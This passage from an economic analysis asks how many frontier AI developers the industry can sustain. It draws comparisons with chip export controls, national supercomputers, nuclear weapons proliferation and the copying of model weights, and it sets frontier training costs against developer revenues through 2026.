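| Amount needed | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for one bomb | Hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier developer |
| Main producers | Plants under government control in several countries | One company, mostly in Taiwan |
| Ordinary use | Limited and closely guarded | Sold and rented worldwide |
| Remote use | Impossible | Possible from another country |
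| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years |

A smuggler could carry enough uranium for a bomb in a small vehicle, but becoming an AI leader takes far more chips than a van could hold. Matching OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would take 1.7 million H100s. At full power these would use about 1.2 gigawatts before cooling, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Data centres of that size are easy to find, although it is harder to tell what their computers are doing. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cut off from new ones would soon fall behind, whereas a country that had already made plutonium could keep its bombs.

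But the number of chips needed for a given level of AI is falling. At the pace Epoch AI researchers estimated, a developer two years from now could match today's best model with about an eighth of the computing. The amount of material needed to make a bomb never fell on that scale. Chip controls might therefore keep a country out of the leading group but not stop it from gaining capabilities that governments now consider dangerous. They would serve Aschenbrenner's goal of staying ahead better than the goal of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

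The controls would also work only while other countries could not make advanced chips themselves. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea all eventually produced their own fissile material, and China already makes some AI chips, though it lacks the best chipmaking machines. The nuclear record suggests that denying a determined state an essential material is more likely to delay it by years than to stop it. But AI models go out of date within months, so a delay of a few years could still decide who leads.

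## The view that governments will pay to keep their own place, as with national supercomputers

Governments own many of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use to simulate weather, earthquakes and nuclear explosions. Governments pay for these computers without expecting a profit. If they funded frontier AI the same way, the industry could keep more leaders than its customers alone would support.

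Supporters of this policy call it sovereign AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell many of the chips, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to produce its own AI, based on its own language, culture and history. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) describes the supercomputers that European governments buy together as part of a strategy for "technological sovereignty" in computing and AI. Kazakhstan has a much smaller machine that supports the development of domestic AI tools, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

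Companies drop out when sales don't cover their sunk costs. A government can continue as long as it values having its own supercomputer more than the computer costs. If ten governments each value having one at $1 billion, all ten will pay for a $600 million computer and none will pay for a $35 billion one. The number of state-backed leaders therefore depends on how fast the cost of staying near the front rises.

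### Thirty-three years of leaders

The longest record of national supercomputers is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers whose owners have submitted results. It has come out twice a year since June 1993. It ranks the machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations, and gives their speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) or exaflops (thousands of petaflops).

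American and Japanese machines shared first place in the 1990s. The table gives the leaders since Japan's Earth Simulator.

| First place from | Country | Machines | Highest speed while first (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Japan | Earth Simulator | 0.036 |
| November 2004 | United States | BlueGene/L, Roadrunner, Jaguar | 1.8 |
| November 2010 | China | Tianhe-1A | 2.6 |
| June 2011 | Japan | K computer | 10.5 |
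| June 2012 | United States | Sequoia, Titan | 17.6 |
| June 2013 | China | Tianhe-2, Sunway TaihuLight | 93 |
| June 2018 | United States | Summit | 149 |
| June 2020 | Japan | Fugaku | 442 |
| June 2022 | United States | Frontier, El Capitan | 1,809 |
| June 2026 | China | LineShine | 2,198 |

The Earth Simulator, which modelled the climate and the movements of the Earth's crust, was almost five times as fast as the American machine it displaced. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, called it a "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The United States took nearly two and a half years to regain first place.

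American machines came first on 38 of the 68 lists up to November 2026, Japanese machines on 17 and Chinese machines on 13. No other country has led. All 22 machines that reached first place belonged to governments or universities, and none stayed there much longer than three and a half years.

### Why the lead kept moving

A government could buy the world's fastest supercomputer for a few hundred million dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of Summit at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Frontier and El Capitan at about $600 million each. El Capitan cost about three times as much as Summit but was twelve times as fast, because chips had improved in the six years between them.

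A country that buys a supercomputer later gets better chips for the same money, so owning the previous fastest machine gives little advantage in the next round, unlike in chipmaking. From 2002 to 2026, the speed of the top machine doubled about every 18 months. At that pace, a country that bought a machine twice as fast as any other could expect to lead for about 18 months.

Governments kept buying supercomputers partly because they needed them for work that no company would do. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since relied on simulations to check its warheads. The supercomputer El Capitan belongs to the weapons laboratory at Livermore.

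### What the November 2026 list leaves out

TOP500 (2026) reported that the ten fastest supercomputers were the same in November 2026 as in June. Five of them run at one exaflop or more: China's LineShine, three machines at American national laboratories, and Germany's JUPITER. Of the other five, two belong to the Italian energy company Eni and one to Microsoft. The remaining two are Japan's Fugaku and Switzerland's Alps.

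As with AI developers, the number of leading countries depends on how close to the front a country must be to count. Three countries have a machine at least 45 per cent as fast as the fastest, and six have one at least about a fifth as fast. Forty-seven countries and territories have at least one machine among the 500.

The list is incomplete because owners don't have to submit results. China had 228 machines on it in November 2019 and 18 in November 2026. Pilz and colleagues say that Chinese owners stopped reporting new systems in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. TechSpot's *China built world most powerful supercomputer using Huawei* (2026) dates the change to 2023. American officials can learn from a published result how capable a machine is and often which chips it uses.

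China was nevertheless known to have several unlisted exaflop-class machines, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). LineShine alone provides 93 per cent of China's computing power on the latest list. It is hard to believe that it provides that much of the country's actual total, since China recently had more listed machines than any other country. The list therefore gives only a minimum for China, which may own a faster computer than LineShine. Some American owners also leave their machines off the list, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) notes.

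Experts who spoke to The Express Tribune (2026) thought China's decision to list LineShine had more to do with showing that it could make its own computing systems than with its position in AI.

### Owning a machine and designing its processors

Six countries have a supercomputer in the top ten of the TOP500 list, but companies from only three countries designed the main processors. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) shows that eight of the ten use chips from the American companies AMD, Intel or Nvidia. The exceptions are LineShine, which uses a Chinese processor, and Fugaku, which uses one from Japan's Fujitsu. Japan spent roughly $1 billion on Fugaku, partly because it paid for a new processor as well as a computer.

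American companies are even more dominant in processors. Intel supplies the main processors for 50.4 per cent of the 500 machines and AMD for 39.8 per cent, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

China's experience shows the risk of depending on another country's chips. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. At the end of that year, 108 of the 109 Chinese machines on the TOP500 list still used American processor technology. Because China had been developing its own chips for years, it could use them to upgrade Tianhe-2, and its next top-ranked machine, Sunway TaihuLight, used Chinese processors throughout. Germany has no comparable alternative to the Nvidia chips in JUPITER.

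### How companies overtook governments

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as machines with chips suitable for training large AI models and at least 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the real shift may have been larger.

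Oak Ridge's Frontier was still the most powerful AI machine in these data in June 2023. A year later, one of Meta's machines had passed it, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus was about fourteen times as powerful as Frontier. The performance of companies' leading machines had been growing 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the gap would widen nearly sixfold in five years.

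Governments kept buying supercomputers, but their budgets grew slowly. AI companies could spend much more because better models attracted customers and investors, who paid for the next machine. By November 2026 the companies' demand was affecting the TOP500, which gained only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) explains that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other components hard to get.

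The largest AI site by power in November 2026 was at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs computers for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, about 35 times the just under 30 megawatts that El Capitan drew in its TOP500 test. The site had cost about $35 billion by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), nearly 60 times as much as El Capitan. Both comparisons are approximate, because Epoch AI expects only four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the cost of El Capitan doesn't include a building.

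SpaceX's Colossus 2 uses slightly less power but has more computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100s. El Capitan's capacity is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, roughly 4 per cent of Colossus 2's.

The TOP500 ranking is also a poor guide to performance in AI. Its test uses high-precision 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because chips can process them faster. On a separate test that allows lower precision, LineShine reached 7.9 exaflops and came fourth, while El Capitan reached 16.7. LineShine has none of the specialised chips that speed up this kind of work.

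### A fast computer is not a frontier model

Having the most powerful AI machine did not make Oak Ridge a frontier AI developer. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on Microsoft's computers, while scientists in many fields shared time on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Oak Ridge had no large team working on a single general-purpose model and no product to sell. Companies can't rely on hardware alone either, since xAI had the largest machine in early 2025 but didn't take a lasting lead.

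Switzerland came closer to turning a national supercomputer into a national model. Its researchers used Alps, now tenth on the list, to train Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. Publishing its training data and methods made it valuable for research, but it was well behind the best commercial models.

A state that wanted a frontier model would have to pay researchers far more than normal public-sector salaries. It would also need training data, reinforcement learning environments, and many trial training runs before the final one. Its staff would then have to start work on the next model almost at once.

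Governments replace national supercomputers more slowly than companies expand the largest AI data centres. Japan's K computer reached first place in the world rankings in 2011 and Fugaku did so in 2020. Fugaku's successor should start work around 2030, according to Science Japan (2025). In AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a government that matched the record today and added nothing more would have about 30 per cent of the leading site's capacity after a year and 9 per cent after two.

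Even the United States government has started on a much smaller scale than American companies. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI for scientific research. The programme's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, has just over 4,000 AI chips and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Lux's peak performance equals that of about 10,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that only about half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest is available to AMD.

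Governments that could buy access to a company's model may still want one they control, just as Europe wanted its own rocket in Ariane 6. Ariane 6 only had to reach orbit to serve that purpose, but a national model three years behind the best ones might guarantee a country some AI in a crisis without making it a leader.

### What a comparable place would cost now

Matching the world's largest AI site today would cost a state about $35 billion, or 0.7 per cent of Germany's annual economic output. But the new site would take around two years to build, and others would be larger by then. Microsoft plans to have about 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that it will cost more than $100 billion.

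Leading developers also use more than one site. Matching the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had in late 2025 would cost a government roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, assuming the power efficiency of Colossus 2 and Epoch AI's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt. If the chips lasted four years, that would be about $13 billion to $15 billion a year before electricity, staff and data.

These prices apply only if the state can get American chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could refuse to supply foreign projects that threatened its lead. Chinese chips would cost more for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, against about $35,000 for the hardware in xAI's first Colossus, although Huawei's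 figure includes the buildings.

At such prices, far fewer governments could afford to stay near the front in AI than in supercomputing. Some might share the cost, as European governments did for Airbus, but their joint developer would add only one leader.

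## The view that no physical industry is a good guide, because model weights can be copied

Some writers think that comparisons with physical industries exaggerate how long an AI developer can keep its lead. A government that cannot spend $35 billion on a data centre can still download a good AI model for free, whereas each new chip factory, airliner or rocket is expensive to build even when the design is finished.

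A follower can match a leading model by copying its weights or by training a similar model more cheaply. Copying costs almost nothing once the follower has the file, but a follower with enough money and skill can train its own model without anyone's permission. Goldstein and Salib, who make the fullest case that leads in AI are short, argue mainly from how cheaply followers can train similar models.

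### Why a monopoly might be short

Goldstein and Salib accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive. But they argue that training an equally good one six months later is cheap, so a developer has little time to charge monopoly prices and can charge them only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

Their main example is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on V3, which performed far better than GPT-4 and had cost just over $5 million to train. V3 was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

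Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following is cheap. First, training methods keep improving, so the cost of reaching a given quality halves about every eight months. Second, capability follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a large multiple of the computing used before, and a follower can save a lot by accepting slightly lower quality.

Researchers at OpenAI estimated such a law in 2020. If C is the computing used in training and k is a constant, a language model's error in predicting text is roughly

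error = k × C^(−0.05)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing then has an error only about 12 per cent larger. The results below combine this law with the eight-month halving. They assume that the leading model cost $1 billion and that cost is proportional to computing.

| Months after the leader | Cost of an equal model | Cost of a model with 5% more error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $377 million |
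| 6 | $595 million | $224 million |
| 12 | $354 million | $133 million |
| 24 | $125 million | $47 million |
| 36 | $44 million | $17 million |

Building an equally good model six months later is still expensive, at about 60 per cent of the original's cost. The argument works better for a follower that waits two years or accepts a slightly worse model. But a small difference in prediction error can mean a large difference in the work a model can do, so customers may pay much more for the better one.

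In Goldstein and Salib's railway comparison, where track costs halve every eight months, a second line built four years after the first would cost a sixty-fourth as much. It would still duplicate the first line, but it would waste so little money that a rival with even slightly better service could afford to build it.

The railway comparison leaves out the leader's progress while followers catch up. Better training methods help the leader as well as its followers, and an AI leader uses them to build a better model. By the time a follower can afford to match the leader's old model, the leader may already have a better one. The same company could therefore take the lead repeatedly, even though falling costs make each lead temporary.

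The argument also doesn't imply that there will be many leaders. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four leading developers each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 per cent as profit, because they compete fiercely with each other and with followers. If that 1 per cent also had to pay for training, all four could stay only if training cost each of them less than $100 billion a year. Someone who accepts the argument in full may therefore expect about as many leaders as Amodei does, but with much lower profits.

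### What the $5 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers the model's final training but not research, staff or failed runs, so critics say it greatly understates what the company spent to develop the model.

Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI also has research costs that could be added to its published figure. They also say that because DeepSeek has now done the research, anyone can train a model as good as V3 for around $5 million.

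Their reply is right about V3, although few companies would pay even $5 million to reproduce a model whose weights are free. It is less convincing as an estimate of what it costs to follow the leader, because the $5 million only covers reaching one fixed level after somebody else has worked out how. A developer that wants to stay six months behind the leader has to match one new model after another, which continually requires researchers, chips and experiments.

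V3 was also cheaper than the general trend would predict. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, and if costs halved every eight months, $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million. DeepSeek's engineers may have been unusually good, or the two companies may have counted different costs.

### What a copy contains

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, common in data centres, could copy it in 14 minutes, and home broadband at 100 megabits a second would take about a day. By contrast, TSMC allowed about four years to reproduce an existing chipmaking process in Arizona.

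A copy of a model's weights is exact, so it can do everything the original can. Its new owner can also adapt it, for instance by training it further on a hospital's records, and this costs far less than training a model from scratch.

The owner of a copied model still needs chips to run it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 14 of them, and in practice a company would use two servers with eight chips each. At about $35,000 a chip, roughly the hardware cost per chip of xAI's first Colossus, one working copy would cost $560,000. Serving millions of people takes many such copies. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) points out that parts of the AI supply chain are monopolies or oligopolies, so even free weights can leave their users dependent on a few suppliers.

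The file also doesn't show how to make a better model, because it doesn't contain the training data, the reinforcement learning environments or the results of failed experiments. A company can use the copy to write training examples for its next model, but it still needs researchers and a great deal of computing power to overtake the developer whose model it copied.

For this reason, copying a model can give it more users but does not create more leaders. If a developer released the world's best model and a thousand companies sold equal amounts of access to it, the HHI for selling access would be just 10, even though only one organisation had trained the model. All thousand sellers would fall behind as soon as another developer produced a better one.

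Copies can still affect the number of leaders indirectly, by giving new developers a better starting point and reducing what existing developers can charge. So far they don't seem to have drawn most consumers away. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the consultancy Fideres, estimates that the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85 per cent in 2025 to about 91 per cent in 2026. Consumers, many of whom use these products for free, care less about price than programmers who use OpenRouter do.

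Copying a model would come closer to matching its developer if AI could do most AI research. A company with the leader's weights would then have the leader's best researchers, in as many copies as its chips could run. It would still need similar computing power to keep up.

### Stolen bomb designs

The history of nuclear weapons seems to support the idea that physical technology is hard to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers received his documents in the second half of 1945 and decided that copying the bomb was safer than using their own design. They took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took.

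MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute such delays to skills that designers have but have not written down. In their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and that perhaps nobody can. Others have to learn it by working with someone who has it, or rediscover it themselves.

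According to MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the same study, the first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, because physicists thought designing a bomb would be easy once they had the material for it. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

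Besides documents, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Afterwards they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work, but Britain still needed five years to build a bomb. An early plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Part of the delay occurred because other parts of the British government wouldn't release skilled people.

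Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so, as MacKenzie acknowledges, these dates can't show how long copying the design alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it could use the country's existing plutonium. It also had access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, but its designers had deliberately tried something new, so the failures are weak evidence about copying.

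Pakistan may come closest to a fair test. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If the reports are true, the gift seems to have made little difference to how fast Pakistan built its own bomb.

Other evidence suggests that missing skills delay a determined country but don't stop it. The first nuclear tests by countries after the United States all seem to have worked. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", and adds that such knowledge can become easier to transfer. For example, a standard method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

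### Why newer weapons are harder to imitate

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to imitate because they have grown more complex. International relations theorists had generally assumed that latecomers save time and money by borrowing from the leader. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's new Dreadnought, but today China struggles to match American fighter aircraft, despite cyber-espionage and far better communications.

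The Washington Post article *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* accepts that theft can help, but argues that a country must first develop the necessary industry and science, and then go through expensive trial and error. An article in War on the Rocks quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Complexity may not explain all the delay, though. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replies that export controls, patents and treaties also slow the spread of weapons, and that governments would not need non-proliferation treaties if technical barriers were high enough. It also criticises Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy fighters it could not have designed.

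Copied weights are more like an imported fighter jet than a stolen blueprint. The recipient gets a finished, working product, but not the ability to design the next one. Unlike a jet's buyer, the recipient can also duplicate the model for as many users as their chips can serve.

The important distinction is therefore whether a copy can be used without its makers' expertise, not whether it is hardware or software. The programs that American weapons designers used in the 1980s had up to a million lines of code, yet a prediction within 25 per cent of a bomb's measured power still counted as pretty good. Designers had to judge which results to trust, and fully training a designer could take ten years. Someone who stole the programs would not have had that judgement. AI weights are different because the file is itself the product. Nobody can read the weights as instructions, but anyone with the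 weights and enough chips can use the model without understanding how it works.

Stealing a leader's weights could therefore spread a dangerous capability quickly without creating another leader. A thief who relied on theft alone would have to steal every new model to keep up.

Training the next model seems to require tacit knowledge, such as which data to trust and which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale. But AI companies can hire people who have that knowledge, whereas Soviet bomb designers couldn't recruit from Los Alamos.

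### If developers stop releasing weights

If every developer stopped releasing weights, nobody could recall the files already downloaded, but those models would soon be outdated. Followers could still train their own models, because neither falling training costs nor the power law depends on anyone releasing weights. They would need more money, though, since they couldn't build on someone else's model.

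Ending free releases would make it harder for new developers to start, but it could increase the number of leaders by enlarging the market. If free models had been halving customers' spending, their disappearance would double the market. Under the square-root formula, the number of firms that could break even would then rise by about 41 per cent.

It would matter more if a leader kept its best model for its own use instead of selling access, as SpaceX did with most of its launches in 2025. Followers could not then train on the model's answers, so the leader's advantage could last longer than Goldstein and Salib expect.

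If an AI developer hid a new kind of model, its rivals would also not know that such a model was possible, and they would try more approaches that fail. The Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that the US government published in 1945, together with Fuchs's documents, gave Soviet designers the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Britain's test in 1952 similarly weakened a French belief that only a superpower could build the bomb.

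Fast imitation gives developers a reason to hide their models. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a follower matches it. If that takes six months, the developer makes a $3 billion profit, but if it takes three, the developer only breaks even. Goldstein and Salib make a related point in defense of some market power. Citing work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they say companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent.

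However, a developer that depends on sales would lose customers if it withheld its best model while a rival offered a similar one, so three or four evenly matched leaders have good reason to keep selling. Withholding makes more sense for a developer that is far ahead, has another source of money, or can earn more by using the model than by selling it.

Delaying releases would also make leaders harder to count. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower finishes and releases an equally capable one the next January. The follower is a year behind, but the releases are only six months apart. A forecaster who looked only at released models could count followers as leaders.

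## Whether frontier costs grow faster than the money available to pay them

The comparisons with chipmaking and airliners lead to a small number of AI leaders only if costs keep outgrowing sales. The comparison with cloud computing needs costs and revenue to settle into balance, so that three or four developers can earn a lasting profit. A forecaster can test these expectations by following one ratio for each developer:

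cost ratio = yearly cost of staying at the frontier ÷ (yearly revenue + outside capital available that year)

A developer whose ratio stays above 1 will run out of money. A ratio below 1 is safer if the money comes from customers, who will probably pay again next year, than if it comes from investors, who may not. Comparing cost with revenue alone is therefore also useful.

### The cost of a frontier model

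Chow estimates that OpenAI spent about $63 million training GPT-4, though OpenAI's figure is over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib repeat speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They also cite a 2024 Epoch AI analysis that found the computing cost of the largest training runs doubled every eight months. At that pace, the cost would have risen from GPT-4's level to between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the speculation is plausible.

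A developer also needs a data centre large enough for the run. The data centre costs far more than the run, which takes up only a fraction of its years in use. The table's data centre costs for 2024 to 2026 come from a forum post, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), and the others from Chow.

| Year | One training run | Data centre for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $63 million to over $100 million (GPT-4) | about $1 billion |
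| 2024 | – | $5 billion to $7 billion |
| 2025 | about $1 billion (GPT-5, speculative) | $7 billion to $11 billion |
| 2026 | – | $35 billion to $45 billion |
| 2028 (projection) | $19 billion | $152 billion to $304 billion |

The 2026 estimate is for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 chips and a gigawatt of power. It is consistent with the roughly $35 billion that Amazon's site at New Carlisle had cost by May 2026. Only one of these numbers, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, comes from a developer.

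### Revenue since 2024

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's figures up to May 2026 come from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026). Its October figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Sherwood News reported OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
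|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| March 2026 | – | over $25 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | – |
| July to August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion |

A run rate overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, about half its run rate at the end of the year. But its recent run rates are consistent with its accounts, since revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

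OpenAI's latest figure is less certain, because the $70 billion or so that Parekh gave may have been a forecast. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

The two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $7 billion at the end of 2024 to about $29 billion a year later and $131 billion in October 2026. The middle estimate of a frontier data centre's cost was 86 per cent of that run rate in 2024 and 31 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough, because a data centre lasts several years and a developer may use more than one, but it does not suggest that costs grew faster than revenue in those two years.

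### Chow's projection for 2028

Chow's projection is the most specific argument that costs will grow faster than the money available. He assumed that developers would keep scaling up their models as fast as OpenAI had between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. After allowing for better training methods, he calculated that the largest training run of 2028 would cost $19 billion, 300 times as much as GPT-4's. His estimate is reasonable, since a cost that doubled every eight months from GPT-4's release would reach between $15 billion and $23 billion by mid-2028.

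He then multiplied by 16, because a data centre that lasts four years has time for sixteen three-month runs, and got $304 billion. The lower figure of $152 billion is based on xAI's data centre in Atlanta, which cost only about twice as much as its chips, whereas GPT-4's cost four times as much as its chips.

Chow calculated that $152 billion would use up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments. The higher figure would take its cash and four years' free cash flow, or all its capacity to borrow. But free cash flow already excludes the money Microsoft spends on data centres, so his test adds the new data centre to everything the company was already building, when it could have redirected some of that spending.

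Technology companies' budgets have also grown quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Both companies planned to spend more in 2026 alone than Chow's lower estimate for a 2028 data centre, but less than his higher one.

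These budgets do not show what a company spends on one model. Amazon's also covers warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and the chips it rents to Anthropic and others. The same chips can train several models and serve customers in between. A developer that rents its computers has almost no capital spending. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $482 million of capital spending in the first half of 2026, against $782 billion of lease obligations. Adding Amazon's spending on chips to Anthropic's rent for them would count the same chips twice.

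Chow was right that frontier spending would strain even very large companies. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and SpaceX had agreed to lease $40 billion of chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). So far, companies have responded to the strain by raising more money rather than giving up.

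### Research and the next model

Goldstein and Salib compare revenue of over $10 billion with costs of $1 billion for training a model and $5 billion for running it. That leaves a developer at least $4 billion, and they conclude that the fixed cost is too small to keep competitors out. They acknowledge in a footnote that frontier developers lose a lot of money, but attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth.

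However, a developer must do that research and train its next model to stay at the frontier, so the cost ratio should include both. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that went to serving customers and marketing, but Goldstein and Salib's comparison still leaves out most of the company's spending. Their $5 billion figure also seems to come from a report on OpenAI's 2024 costs, although they compare it with 2025 revenue.

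Amodei's explanation to Patel, that each model makes money while the company loses it, takes the next model into account. If a company trains one model a year, then

company's result = cost of this year's model × (m − g)

m is what a dollar of training brings in a year later, after the cost of running the model, and g is the cost of training the next model divided by the cost of training the current one. In Amodei's example m is 3 and g is 10, so a company whose model cost $1 billion brings in $3 billion, spends $10 billion on the next model, and loses $7 billion. It would make $1 billion if training costs doubled and break even if they tripled, which is about how fast he says computing is growing each year.

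We can estimate real values from Anthropic's share prospectus. The table uses figures from Hindustan Times and from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the computing used for research.

| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Left after serving customers, partner fees and marketing | $0.02 billion | $10.7 billion |
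| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| All research, staff and other remaining costs | $2.1 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Remaining costs as a share of revenue | 183% | 70% |

Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. Its spending on research, staff and everything else apart from serving customers and paying partners grew about 5.4-fold, much faster than the threefold pace Amodei described. After serving customers and paying partners, Anthropic had about $5 left for every $5.40 of this other spending, so it made a small operating loss.

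Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.60 in the third quarter as computing costs grew. Khaleej Times reports an "additional $5 billion" in these costs, which makes sense only as the increase over the second quarter. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion, so Anthropic spent almost all of the increase on more computing. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) puts the company's operating loss for the first nine months at $1.3 billion, on revenue of roughly $33 billion.

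### Paying for computing ordered in advance

Anthropic has ordered far more computing capacity than it now uses. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than Anthropic's revenue run rate in October 2026, although the computers will serve customers as well as train models.

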